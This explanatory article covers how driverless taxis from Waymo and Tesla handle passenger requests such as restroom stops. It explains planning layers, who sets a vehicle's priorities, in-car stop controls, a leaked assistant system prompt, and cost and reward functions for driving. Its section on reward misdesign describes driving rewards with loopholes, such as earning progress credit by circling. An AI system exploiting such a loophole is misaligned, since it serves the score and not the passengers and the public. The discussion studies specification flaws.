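# Passenger preferences in autonomous vehicles, and who sets the vehicle's priorities

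## What a driving system decides, and who gives it instructions

An autonomous vehicle drives on public roads without a person steering or supervising it, but its passengers may still want to arrive sooner, avoid a certain road, or make a stop they didn't plan when they booked. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi might need a restroom halfway across town. A car that can manage the original trip can usually also pull in at a café and let the passenger out. Whether it does depends on which requests the company behind the car passes to the driving system (the software and hardware that steer, brake and choose the path), and on which rules outrank those requests. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, lets riders add stops on the way but warns them that the car will not wait and may leave to serve someone else.

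### Route, manoeuvre, path and speed

Engineers commonly divide a driving system's planning into three layers. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls them route planning, behaviour planning and trajectory planning, though other papers use different names for roughly the same layers. The top layer picks a sequence of roads from start to destination. The middle layer chooses manoeuvres, such as following the car ahead, changing lanes or yielding. The bottom layer works out the exact path and speed for the next short stretch, and the steering and brakes then carry out that plan.

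A request for a restroom stop enters at the top layer, route planning. The review calls this a static problem because the answer does not depend on moment-to-moment interactions with other traffic. Standard methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm treat the road network as junctions joined by segments, give each segment a weight (such as its length or travel time) and find the chain of segments with the lowest total. If $d(x,y)$ is the lowest total from $x$ to $y$, a stop at $w$ on the way from $a$ to $b$ adds $d(a,w) + d(w,b) - d(a,b)$ to the trip. Suppose the passenger is 15 minutes from the destination. Stopping at a café 3 minutes away, with 20 minutes of driving after it, adds 8 minutes, while stopping at a library 10 minutes away, with 6 minutes after it, adds only 1. A computer can do this arithmetic easily, and *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which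 lists the user's preferences among the inputs to this layer, points out that ordinary satellite navigation already replans in this way.

The middle layer is harder because other people on the road may do several different things. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), planners at this level often use Markov decision processes, which evaluate each possible action by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A passenger's preference for overtaking a slow cyclist, or for staying in one lane and accepting the delay, applies at this layer. Preferences for gentle braking or a wider gap to the kerb apply at the bottom layer.

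A request to stop has to pass through all three layers, starting at the top. The route layer receives a new goal, the middle layer moves the car towards the kerb, and the bottom layer brakes into a gap, if there is one. Road closures, parked cars and no-stopping kerbs can all keep a Waymo car from the exact spot a rider wants, so the rider may have to walk the rest of the way. That is a real problem for someone who urgently needs a restroom, even though no one at the company has refused the request.

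Some newer systems, called end-to-end systems, replace the three separate pieces of software with one neural network that learns to go from sensor data to driving actions. Tesla describes version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software this way, and Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that the software also learns navigation at the start and end of a trip from the routes that other Teslas usually take. In such a system, the three layers are better understood as kinds of decision than as components, and somebody still has to supply the destination.

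California's regulations make the same distinction. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, defines the "dynamic driving task" as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, braking and planning manoeuvres, but not scheduling trips or choosing destinations and waypoints. A restroom stop is a waypoint, so choosing to make one is not part of driving under this definition. The rules describe a passenger as someone who may summon a vehicle or enter a destination but has no role in operating it.

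The passenger sets the start and end of the trip, but the system chooses the route. Waymo tells riders in its *Fully autonomous FAQs* that the technology decides the route "all on its own", and says on a help page that the best route for its cars may differ from a human driver's, for instance because the car goes around a busy intersection.

Both also work within the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, times of day and other conditions in which a driving system is built to operate. The system can't drive a passenger to a restroom outside that domain. A taxi company may serve an even smaller area, since it may have its own reasons to avoid a district that its cars could handle.

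### Owned cars and driverless taxis

How much any of this binds the person in the car depends on the car's level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, a human does part or all of the driving. At Level 3, the system drives but may need a person to take over. At Level 4, it does not need a person to take over within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. At Level 5, the system is not limited to a particular set of conditions.

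Most of the automation that private owners can buy today needs a supervising driver. Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026) reports that drivers using Tesla's system, the best-known example, must stay attentive and are fully responsible. A driver who needs a restroom can take the wheel and drive to one. The developer, meaning the company that builds the driving system and sets its objectives, still decides which adjustments the driver can make without taking over. In version 15 of Tesla's system, according to Teslarati, the car can now slow down when it detects a speed camera, and the driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car stores the location and no longer slows there. Drivers have this option because Tesla built it, and an owner who wanted something Tesla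 had not foreseen would find no setting for it.

People who own self-driving cars may still have to answer to a taxi company. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2026 that customers' cars might drive unsupervised in the United States from the second quarter of 2027. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that owners would first add their cars to a taxi network that Tesla controls, and only in areas where that network already runs. If the plan takes effect in this form, Tesla will manage the trips in cars that its customers own.

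A passenger in a driverless taxi neither owns nor supervises the car. Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying the public in Austin in September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Waymo's service is much larger, with about 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week by the company's count in *Advice, not control* (2026). A passenger who disagrees with such a car cannot overrule it by hand, and can only make requests through the channels that the operator, the company running the service, has chosen to build.

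### Who has a claim on the car's behaviour

A car may carry several passengers with different needs. Waymo's *Hailing your trip* allows up to four riders, and one may need a restroom while another has a train to catch. The account holder may not be in the car. Waymo (2025) announced a business programme that lets employers and universities manage users and monitor rides. Reuters reported that it gives them control over where, when and how staff travel. Waymo's *Business profiles* mentions limits by day, time and location on the rides an organisation will sponsor. A detour during a sponsored trip could therefore concern an employer as well as the rider. The owner of a private car has a comparable role, choosing among the available settings, and may lend the car to someone with quite different preferences.

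The developer has the widest influence because its choices apply to every car that runs the software. Waymo says in its FAQs that its system is designed to be "cautious and defensive" and that riders may notice more sudden braking than they are used to. Riders do not choose this style. The operator sets the service area, the hours and the number of stops a trip may have. It can also rule things out for reasons that have little to do with steering. Waymo riders, for instance, can stop for a meal at the kerb but cannot take the car through a drive-through. Waymo is both developer and operator, so its riders cannot easily tell whether a refusal comes from how the software was developed or how the service is run.

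Passengers can talk to remote staff, but those staff have limited powers. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles. Waymo says they answer specific questions from the driving system, which can use or reject their advice. They do not watch each car. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Aurora, which builds driverless trucks, similarly said in a reply published by Senator Markey's office that its system acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. These are the companies' own descriptions. All seven operators in the senator's inquiry claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says that a federal investigation of an incident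 involving a Waymo casts doubt on the claim.

California's definition of a remote assistant includes someone who can give a vehicle "revised goals and/or tasks", which seems wide enough to cover sending it to a restroom, though a company may not authorise its staff to do that. A taxi driver both hears a passenger's request and controls the car, but in a driverless car those roles are separate. Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a problem this separation can cause. Remote staff can't shake a sleeping passenger awake as a driver could. They can speak through the loudspeakers and look through the cameras, and if nobody answers, company protocols often require them to call 911. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of them ended with a trip to hospital.

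Regulators mostly act on whole fleets. California's DMV can limit a fleet's size, service area and speed, or its use in certain weather, as SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026) reports. Local emergency officials can intervene much faster. They can order an area cleared, and the company must then direct its cars out within two minutes, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. If the café with the restroom is inside that area, the car can't stop there for the passenger.

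A car's decisions also affect other road users, who have no app or account for giving it instructions. A survey in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) described a passenger who wants to pass a cyclist to reach the office on time, a cyclist who wants a safe distance, and a road policymaker who wants both to keep to lanes marked by solid yellow lines. Respondents had to rank the three and give reasons. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) evaluates the car's path using numerical weights for a similar group, with a driver in place of the passenger. The analysis starts by giving each party a weight of one third, which is itself a choice someone had to make, and then tries other weights.

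### Three kinds of wish

Passengers' wishes fall into three kinds, according to what they ask of the car and who bears the cost:

- **Where to go and stop.** A new destination, a restroom stop, a different drop-off point. The cost is mostly time, the passenger's own and the operator's, since a car on a detour is not free for the next customer.
- **How to drive.** Within the law, a car can follow closely or hang back, accelerate briskly or gently, and change lanes often or seldom. Fellow passengers feel the difference, and so to some extent does the traffic around the car.
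- **What risk or lawbreaking to accept.** Speeding, crossing a solid line, stopping in a bus lane. Part of the cost falls on people who never agreed to the trip.

A passenger who urgently needs a restroom can express all three kinds of wish within a minute by asking the car to stop at a café, drive faster and use the bus lane. The kinds do not match the layers of planning exactly, because a risky wish can concern the stopping place, the manoeuvre or the speed. The wording of a wish does not always show which kind it is, either. "Get me there sooner" may require only brisker acceleration, but behind the cyclist in the survey it means crossing a solid line. Tesla's speed-camera option is also a borderline case, since a driver who keeps to the limit has little reason to slow down for a camera.

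### Value specification

Somebody has to decide in advance how the car will treat such requests and put that decision into a form its software can use. This is value specification: stating which values a system should follow, and in what order of priority, in a form the system can act on. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes it as an approach in which designers specify, extract or learn a representation of human values and then optimise the system's behaviour towards it. The paper argues that the approach has a ceiling, which becomes a safety problem for the most capable AI systems, though it does not call the approach useless. A taxi choosing where to stop is far less capable than those systems, and the difficulties it raises are more mundane.

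Telling a taxi to do what the passenger wants does not fully specify how it should behave. People have long worried that machines will follow orders too literally. Soares observes in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine will act as programmed, but its formal specification may not match what people intended. The standard illustration is a car that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible. In the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the car obeys, and its passenger arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates doing what a person instructs from doing what the person intends, and adds that following intentions is not enough either, because a system must also act sensibly in situations where nobody has formed any.

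Even a request for a restroom leaves the car to choose between a café 3 minutes away and a library that barely lengthens the trip. The right choice depends on urgency, which the passenger may not have mentioned and may not want to discuss. Observing what people choose helps only partly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that preferences can be underspecified, misinformed or harmful, and can adapt to whatever people have become used to. A misinformed passenger might, for example, choose a café that closed an hour ago.

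Even if the car interpreted a passenger's wish perfectly, the instruction would not specify which passenger takes priority when two disagree, how much the employer's limits matter, or what the cyclist is owed. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, and their definition of value alignment includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. Sometimes no available action meets every demand. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) proposes that developers plan for those cases from the start by extending the operational design domain to cover values as well as roads and weather. The extended domain would rank the system's goals and state when the system may resolve a conflict itself and when it must hand over control. In a car without a steering wheel, the system could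 not hand control to the passenger.

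## How a passenger asks a driverless car to stop

Waymo riders who need a restroom can change the destination, add a stop, or press a "Pull over" button. Each option affects the rest of the ride differently. The "Pull over" button is often the worst choice for someone who needs a restroom, even though it sounds the most useful in an emergency. Tesla's Cybercab has more controls than Waymo for stopping in a hurry, but fewer for planning a stop.

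### Changing the destination or adding a stop

The simplest way to stop at a café is to make it the new destination. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California commission that licenses its passenger service, riders can change the drop-off point on the in-car screen or in the app, even after the car has arrived. Waymo tells app users to open the trip, tap "Edit trip", and pick a suggested spot or choose one on the map. The trip then ends at the café, and the rider has to book another car to reach the original destination.

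Adding a stop leaves the original destination in place. Waymo's *Changes to our multi-stop trips* (February 2024) introduced a small fee for each extra stop, with a maximum of four, and promised that riders would see the new price whenever they added a stop or changed the destination. The company said this was still cheaper than booking each leg separately. *Changes to multi-stop trips* (April 2024) limited each stop to 30 minutes "to maximize efficiency for this service". According to Waymo's *Announcements*, which gives the fullest version of the rules, riders can still make up to four stops. They can spend 5 minutes at a stop if they stay in the car and up to 30 minutes if they get out, after which the trip ends automatically.

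A planned restroom stop would go roughly like this. The rider finds a café in the app, adds it to the trip and checks the new price. The car lets the rider out as near to the café as it can. The rider has to take everything along, because the car then drives away. When ready to leave, the rider taps a large blue button in the app to call a different car, which usually comes to where the first one stopped. That car continues to the original destination. If the rider is gone for more than 30 minutes, Waymo discards the itinerary and charges the base fare again for the next trip.

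The wait for the second car can easily take longer than the detour. The café in the earlier example added 8 minutes of driving, so a 10-minute wait would more than double the delay. Tech Brew (2021) reported that Waymo usually estimated 5 to 10 minutes for a pickup, but its reporter once waited half an hour after calling a car at 5:30 in the afternoon. Waymo's fleet is far larger now, so those waits may be out of date. Still, a rider who stops for 3 minutes to use a restroom could wait longer than that for the next car.

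The rider also has to be ready when the second car comes. At an ordinary pickup, a Waymo car waits up to 5 minutes, or less on a busy road where it would block traffic, and Waymo may charge a fee if nobody appears. A rider who has trouble getting back to the car can ask support staff to delay its departure. Waymo says they typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds.

Waymo's rules are awkward for people travelling together. Riders may not leave belongings or another passenger behind in the car, and the account holder must accompany any guests for the whole trip. If the account holder needs the restroom, everyone has to get out. If a guest needs it, the account holder can apparently stay in the car, since the rules permit waiting while someone else gets in or out. But the 5-minute limit would apply, and Waymo does not guarantee waiting times in every area.

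A guest also has less control over the trip. In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, a Waymo spokesperson says riders can change the destination or add stops in the app at any time, but the app is normally on the account holder's phone. Anyone in the car can use the in-car screen to call support, make the car pull over, or move the drop-off point. Waymo mentions no way to add a stop from the screen. So a guest whose host has fallen asleep could end the ride for both of them, but might not be able to add a restroom stop and then continue the trip.

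### Why a pull-over is a poor restroom stop

Riders can end a Waymo trip early by pressing the "Pull over" button, which is in the app and among the cabin controls on the in-car screen. The car confirms the request with a sound and a message that it is looking for a safe place to stop. The rider can still cancel the request. Otherwise the car stops, the rider gets out, and the trip ends. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, support staff may call into the car to check on the rider, unless the ride was almost over.

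The car looks for a safe kerb, and nothing in Waymo's description suggests that its choice depends on what is nearby. It could stop outside a row of houses, or beside a park whose toilets closed at dusk. The rider would then have to find a toilet on foot and book another car to finish the journey. A rider who instead added a stop at a café would arrive near it and still have the rest of the trip in the app.

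Pulling over makes more sense when the rider can already see the café. It may save a minute of typing and searching, and a rider in real distress might gladly give up the car for that. But if the kerb outside the café is full, the car could drive past and stop farther away.

A rider who doesn't reach a restroom in time may also have to pay for cleaning. An older Waymo notice sets a fee of $50 for a mess the rider reports during the trip and $100 for a first mess the rider doesn't report. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* lists a $150 fee for severe messes, including "biowaste".

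A car may also pull over when no passenger has asked it to. If Waymo's support staff see behaviour that may be criminal, they end the trip so that the car can pull over, and they call 911. Tesla warns that a Cybercab may pull over or cancel the trip when it detects that someone is not using a seat belt properly, so a passenger who unbuckles in a hurry could end the ride by accident.

### How the car chooses where to stop

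Waymo says it puts the safety of riders and other road users first when its cars choose a place to pull over. It also considers the laws on stopping and parking, the quality of the rider's experience, and effects on the neighbourhood such as congestion. The car uses what it detects at that moment, such as an empty stretch of kerb or other road users nearby, along with detailed maps that record features such as the type of road. Waymo takes the same approach to ordinary drop-offs and to rarer cases, such as when the driving system fails and the car has to reach what California's rules call a "minimal risk condition".

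Suppose the car is approaching the café and has three possible places to stop: a bus stop right outside, a legal gap just beyond it, and an empty kerb around the corner, two minutes' walk away. Parking rules exclude the bus stop. The gap would suit the rider better than the corner, but the car would hold up a line of traffic while it manoeuvred in. Waymo's filing gives no weights for comparing the rider's convenience with the delay to others, so the rider can't work out in advance how far the walk will be, though the app gives an estimate when it proposes a drop-off point.

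A human driver might have used the bus stop. Tech Brew noted in 2021 that a taxi or Uber driver may be willing to drop someone in a fire lane, but a Waymo car won't. The government decided where stopping was legal, and Waymo decided which of those places were safe. For most riders this caution means a short walk, but it is a bigger problem for someone who can't walk far or can't wait.

Riders have some influence over where the car stops. One accessibility setting tells the system to minimise walking, even if this means a longer drive, and makes the car much less likely to stop on the wrong side of the street. After arriving at a drop-off point, a rider can also tap "Pull ahead" to see the next suitable place, then accept it or cancel. This would help a rider whose car has stopped a little short of a café, but only if the next place is nearer the door.

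A freeway shoulder is a dangerous place to pull over because someone normally gets out of the car and walks away. When Waymo opened freeway routes to some riders in November 2025, it said that cars needing to pull over would aim to leave the freeway first and find a safe spot on a nearby road, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Stopping in a freeway lane is even more dangerous, and Waymo lets its incident team move a car from there onto the shoulder if possible, but only at very low speed and over a very short distance.

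At 60 miles an hour, a car takes 4 minutes to reach an exit 4 miles ahead, and it starts looking for a kerb only after leaving the freeway. Stopping sooner on the shoulder would be little help to a rider who needs a restroom. Adding a stop at a petrol station near the exit would suit that rider better than pressing "Pull over" and being left at whichever kerb the car finds.

### When riders and the company disagree about a stop

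A pull-over appeared to go wrong in Austin in 2025. Becky Navarro and her companions said their Waymo stopped on the MoPac Expressway and would not move or let them out while other drivers honked. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* describes a video in which the screen displays "please exit now" while Navarro argues with a support agent. The Daily Dot quotes the agent as saying "there's no way for us to just physically move the cars". Navarro said the doors unlocked only after the group threatened to broadcast live on TikTok.

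Waymo disputed nearly all of this. Its spokesperson said that the passengers had pressed the "pull over" button and that the car had stopped at the side of a 30 mph road with a sidewalk. According to Waymo, they could have left at any time by pulling the door handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it, and nobody at the company had unlocked it remotely. IBTimes UK's headline puts "user error" in quotation marks, as if quoting Waymo, but the phrase does not appear in the statement the article quotes.

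The two accounts conflict on where the car was and whether the door would open, and the article includes no vehicle records or independent witness to settle either point. If Waymo is right about the button, though, the argument in the video is easier to understand. In that case, the passengers had ended their trip, so the screen displayed a request to leave. They thought they still had a ride and wanted the car to take them somewhere better, which the agent couldn't arrange.

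Waymo's choice of words may add to the confusion. Its spokesperson told The Daily Dot that riders can always "pause their ride and exit the vehicle when desired". But in its filing with the California commission, Waymo describes the button as a way to end the trip early. A passenger who expects a pause might press the button for a restroom stop, leave a bag on the seat and come back to find the car gone.

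Calling support does not always stop the car. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, January 2025) describes a rider whose taxi drove in circles and nearly made him late for a flight. The rider's video shows that customer service could do little to stop it.

### Asking out loud

A taxi passenger who needs a restroom would normally tell the driver. In December 2025, Jane Manchun Wong published *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*, which includes the system prompt she had found in the code of Waymo's app. A system prompt is the instructions a model is given on how to behave before anyone speaks to it. This one was for an unreleased voice assistant based on Gemini, Google's AI model, and ran to more than 1,200 lines.

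The assistant in these instructions could adjust the temperature, fan and cabin lights, pause or skip music, look up the car's location and call support. It had no means of stopping the car or changing its route. What it could do was direct riders to the right control, and Waymo had written different replies for different ways of asking to stop:

- To "stop here" or "let me out" while the car was moving, the assistant would reply that it couldn't stop the car or change the route. It would suggest the app for a new drop-off point and the pull-over button for an urgent stop.
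- If the rider said the same thing while the car was waiting at a traffic light, the assistant would mention only the pull-over button, as a way to end the ride early.
- If the rider added "now", as in "Can I get out now?", and the car was still approaching its destination, the assistant would reply that the rider could get out once the car had stopped there.
- If the request concerned safety or an emergency, the assistant would recommend the pull-over button for an urgent stop and the support button for other problems.

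Waymo probably wrote the reply to "now" for a rider who is almost at the destination and reaches for the door too soon. But the condition as written could also cover a car that is still twenty minutes away. In that case, a rider who urgently needed to get out and said "now" would not be told about the pull-over button. The calmer request "stop here" would have given that rider more useful advice.

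Waymo instructed its assistant to treat "Stop" on its own as a request to end the conversation, and to explain which button would switch the assistant off. A frightened passenger who shouted "Stop" at the car could have received those directions instead of help stopping the car. Models don't always follow their instructions word for word, and the assistant might have guessed the meaning from context, but relying on wording alone to detect urgency is still risky.

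The assistant was firmer in refusing requests about driving. Waymo's examples were "Go faster", "Turn here" and "Drive more aggressively". Each time, the assistant had to say immediately that it could not control the driving system, which Waymo calls the Waymo Driver, and reassure the rider that the system was built to drive safely and obey traffic laws. It could offer an arrival time instead. According to The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook*, the instructions often pair a wrong answer with a right one. For a rider who was running late, the wrong answer was that the assistant had no access to the car's speed, and the right one was that the Waymo Driver was "in full control". Waymo may have worried that the first answer would lead riders to look for someone who did have access.

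The assistant was to refuse requests about places slightly differently. If a rider asked for a drop-off on the other side of the street, the assistant would say that it couldn't change the location "just yet" and refer the rider to the app. The sample reply about speed contains no "yet", which could mean that Waymo expected to let the assistant handle destinations some day but had no such plan for driving style. The evidence is weak because it rests on two words in an unreleased draft. Waymo's spokesperson, Julia Ilina, told TechCrunch at the time that some of the features the company was working on "may or may not come to our rider experience".

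Waymo released a version of the Gemini assistant in July 2026 for its new electric vehicle, the Ojai. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, riders can ask Gemini to request a pull-over. Gemini controls nothing else about the car's movement or routing, and it has no access to live driving data. Researchers have tested cars that adjust their driving in response to speech, but Waymo's passengers still can't use Gemini to get a gentler turn or a faster ride.

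A passenger who is ill or can't see the screen well may find it easier to ask for a pull-over by voice. On the screen layout that Wong found, a rider had to open the cabin controls, tap "Pull over" and then confirm. However, Gemini remains inactive until someone presses its icon.

Gemini helps less with a restroom stop. A rider can ask it for the best coffee shop nearby, one of Waymo's examples, but must then enter the address in the app to get there. The only instruction Gemini can pass to the driving system is to end the ride.

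### Tesla's controls for stopping quickly

Tesla riders change their destination in the Robotaxi app. Tesla's *Rider Guide* for the Cybercab, dated 4 September 2026, has no instructions for adding a stop. A rider following the guide would have to make the café the new destination and then book a second ride, as a Waymo rider would after changing the destination. The guide gives much more information about stopping immediately.

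Tesla recommends that riders touch "Pull Over" on the screen if they want to end the trip but are in no immediate danger. The app has the same function. The car then stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, and a support representative may speak to the rider through the cabin speakers. Tesla warns that stopping may take longer on a highway. It doesn't say whether the car would use the shoulder or first look for an exit, as Waymo's cars aim to do.

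There is also a physical STOP button between the two dome lights. Pressing it makes what Tesla calls "an immediate pull over request", which ends the ride and connects the passenger to support. The name is a little misleading, because the car pulls over rather than stopping where it is. Tesla reserves the button for emergencies, but its guide also lists it with the app as a way to request an ordinary roadside stop. Its advantage is probably that a passenger can find it without searching a screen.

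If a passenger pulls the door lever all the way up during a ride, the door opens mechanically, and the car ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can. Tesla tells passengers to do this only if they are in imminent danger or the car has failed to respond to a pull-over request. It warns that ending a trip improperly could cause a crash and injure or kill the people inside.

A light pull on the same lever opens the door at the end of an ordinary trip. A light pull during the ride does not stop the car, so Tesla has allowed for a passenger who touches the lever by mistake. But the car's response still depends on how hard someone pulls, and a person in a panic is likely to pull hard. A full pull can also damage the window or trim.

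Tesla says that on a highway, a full pull of the lever "might initiate a pull over instead of an immediate stop", probably because drivers behind would have little time to react to a car that stopped in a fast lane. The guide doesn't give the speed at which this change happens or say whether it always does. A passenger who pulls the lever on a highway because the car has ignored a pull-over request may therefore still not get an immediate stop.

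The Cybercab can also stop in its lane without anyone asking. Tesla says its taxis are designed to stop where they are after a collision, turn on the hazard lights and connect the passengers to support. If the car keeps moving, passengers should use "Pull Over". A stop in the lane would not help a passenger who needs a restroom, because it would leave that person in traffic with no ride.

The table shows what the two companies let riders ask for. It lists Waymo's voice assistant separately because the assistant can do much less than the app.

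| What the passenger wants | Waymo, by app or in-car screen | Waymo, by voice in the Ojai | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned stop | Yes, in the app; up to 4 stops of 30 minutes, and a different car continues the trip | No | No instructions in the guide |
| New destination | Yes, by app or screen | No | Yes, in the app |
| Pull-over | Yes; ends the ride | Yes; ends the ride | Yes, by touchscreen, app or STOP button; ends the ride |
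| Immediate stop | No separate control listed | No | Full pull on the door lever, for emergencies only; may become a pull-over at high speed |
| Change of speed | No control listed | No | No control listed |

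## How driving objectives are written down

When a rider adds a stop, the driving system still chooses how to get there and where to pull in. To do this, it needs an objective, a statement of what makes one path better than another. Developers can write the objective as a sum of penalties, as conditions that every path must meet, or as a ranked list of rules. They can also have the system learn it from how people drive or from how people rate driving. One system can combine several of these methods. The methods differ in who supplies the numbers and in how much influence a passenger's wishes can have.

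### Adding up costs

A cost function is a formula that scores each possible path, so that the system can choose the one with the lowest score. The usual form is a weighted sum. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, write it as

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\varphi_j(s)$$

Here $s$ is a path, each $\varphi_j(s)$ measures one feature of it, such as its duration in minutes or the harshness of its braking, and $w_j$ is the weight on that feature. In reinforcement learning, where software improves by trial and error, researchers call the score a reward and have the system seek the highest total. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat costs and rewards as equivalent, since a reward is a cost multiplied by −1.

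The developer's engineers choose the features in the formula and usually their weights, which determine how the car trades one feature against another. If a minute of delay has a penalty of 1 and a hard stop has a penalty of 3, the car will take up to three minutes longer to avoid one hard stop. A passenger can influence the result only if the developer lets them change a weight, or if the formula has a term for what they want.

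The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A passenger who is 24 minutes from the destination needs a restroom. The car can go to a petrol station, stop in a bus lane beside a public toilet, or drive on. It scores each option like this:

$$\text{cost} = \text{detour minutes} + u \times \text{minutes until a restroom} + 10 \text{ if the stop is illegal}$$

The weight $u$ stands for urgency. It is the number of minutes of detour the passenger would accept to shorten the wait by one minute.

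| Option | Detour (min) | Wait for a restroom (min) | Legal? | Cost | At $u=0.2$ | At $u=0.5$ | At $u=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station | 5 | 6 | Yes | $5+6u$ | 6.2 | **8** | 17 |
| Bus lane | 1 | 1 | No | $11+u$ | 11.2 | 11.5 | **13** |
| Drive on | 0 | 24 | Yes | $24u$ | **4.8** | 12 | 48 |

The car drives on when $u$ is below about 0.28, because $24u$ is then less than $5+6u$. It goes to the petrol station for values up to 1.2, where $5+6u$ equals $11+u$. Above 1.2 it stops in the bus lane.

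A value of 1.2 describes someone who minds a minute of waiting slightly more than a minute of extra driving, which must be true of most people who badly need a restroom. Somebody at the company decided that an illegal stop was as bad as ten minutes of detour. With that penalty, stopping in the bus lane scored best for this passenger, even though nobody at the company had to decide that such a passenger may break the law.

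A bigger penalty raises the value of $u$ above which the car chooses the bus lane, but that threshold also depends on what else is nearby. If the penalty is $P$, the petrol station and the bus lane tie at $u = (P-4)/5$, so raising the penalty from 10 to 100 moves the threshold from 1.2 to 19.2. If the petrol station were 21 minutes away instead of 6, the threshold for the same penalty of 100 would be 4.8. A cap on $u$ has the same weakness. With the original penalty of 10 and a cap of 1, the car would never choose the bus lane over a station 6 minutes away, but it could still choose it over one 21 minutes away.

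### When the weights are wrong

Some published driving rewards have much worse exchange rates than this one. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. They devised eight sanity checks that designers can apply to a reward before any car learns from it.

One way to check a reward function is to score two trips that everyone would rank the same way and see whether the scores match that ranking. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the car that crashed higher than the parked car.

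Another check measures how much risk a reward accepts. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip, there is some success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Solving for $p$ gives the highest crash rate at which driving still has a higher expected reward than not driving. For the strictest of the nine rewards, that rate is 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and the researchers say that real-world standards shouldn't apply to it.

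An example with invented figures shows why these rewards fell so far short. Suppose that a completed 10 km trip earns 100 points, a parked car earns none, and a crash halfway scores −10,000. Driving then breaks even with staying parked at one crash per 100 completed trips, or about 1,000 km. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. For the reward to break even at that distance, a crash would have to score about −8.3 million. A designer who adjusts the weights by hand until the car seems to drive well is unlikely to arrive at such a number, and all eight research groups that explained their methods to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error.

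One argument for mild crash penalties is that a system losing millions of points for each early mistake may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a system that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final penalty should reflect how bad a crash is, regardless of what makes training convenient.

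Several of the other checks concern what a designer has chosen to measure. In 13 of the 19 papers, the formula rewarded a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of a result. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. A reward for progress has a loophole if the car can collect it repeatedly by driving in circles. Anything the designer leaves out has no effect on the car's choices. A formula without a term for restrooms gives the same results as the example with $u$ set to zero, so the car drives on.

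Even "progress towards the destination" is hard to score. If each kilometre earns the same credit, a service that always leaves its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service for their own commutes. The value of a drop-off point also depends on what the passenger plans to do there. In their example, a trip to a drug store could be for urgently needed medicine or for a snack. They suggest letting passengers choose to mark a trip as highly important.

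That suggestion would let the passenger change the objective directly, because declaring urgency sets the value of $u$. In a plain weighted sum, though, declaring urgency would also make the bus lane more attractive. Knox and colleagues propose another way to make weights less arbitrary, by pricing every outcome in money, perhaps based on what people say they would pay for it. Governments already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. The designer could use such prices to justify a penalty of 10 or 100 for an illegal stop, but a sufficiently desperate or wealthy passenger might still be willing to pay more than the penalty.

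### Conditions that nothing can buy off

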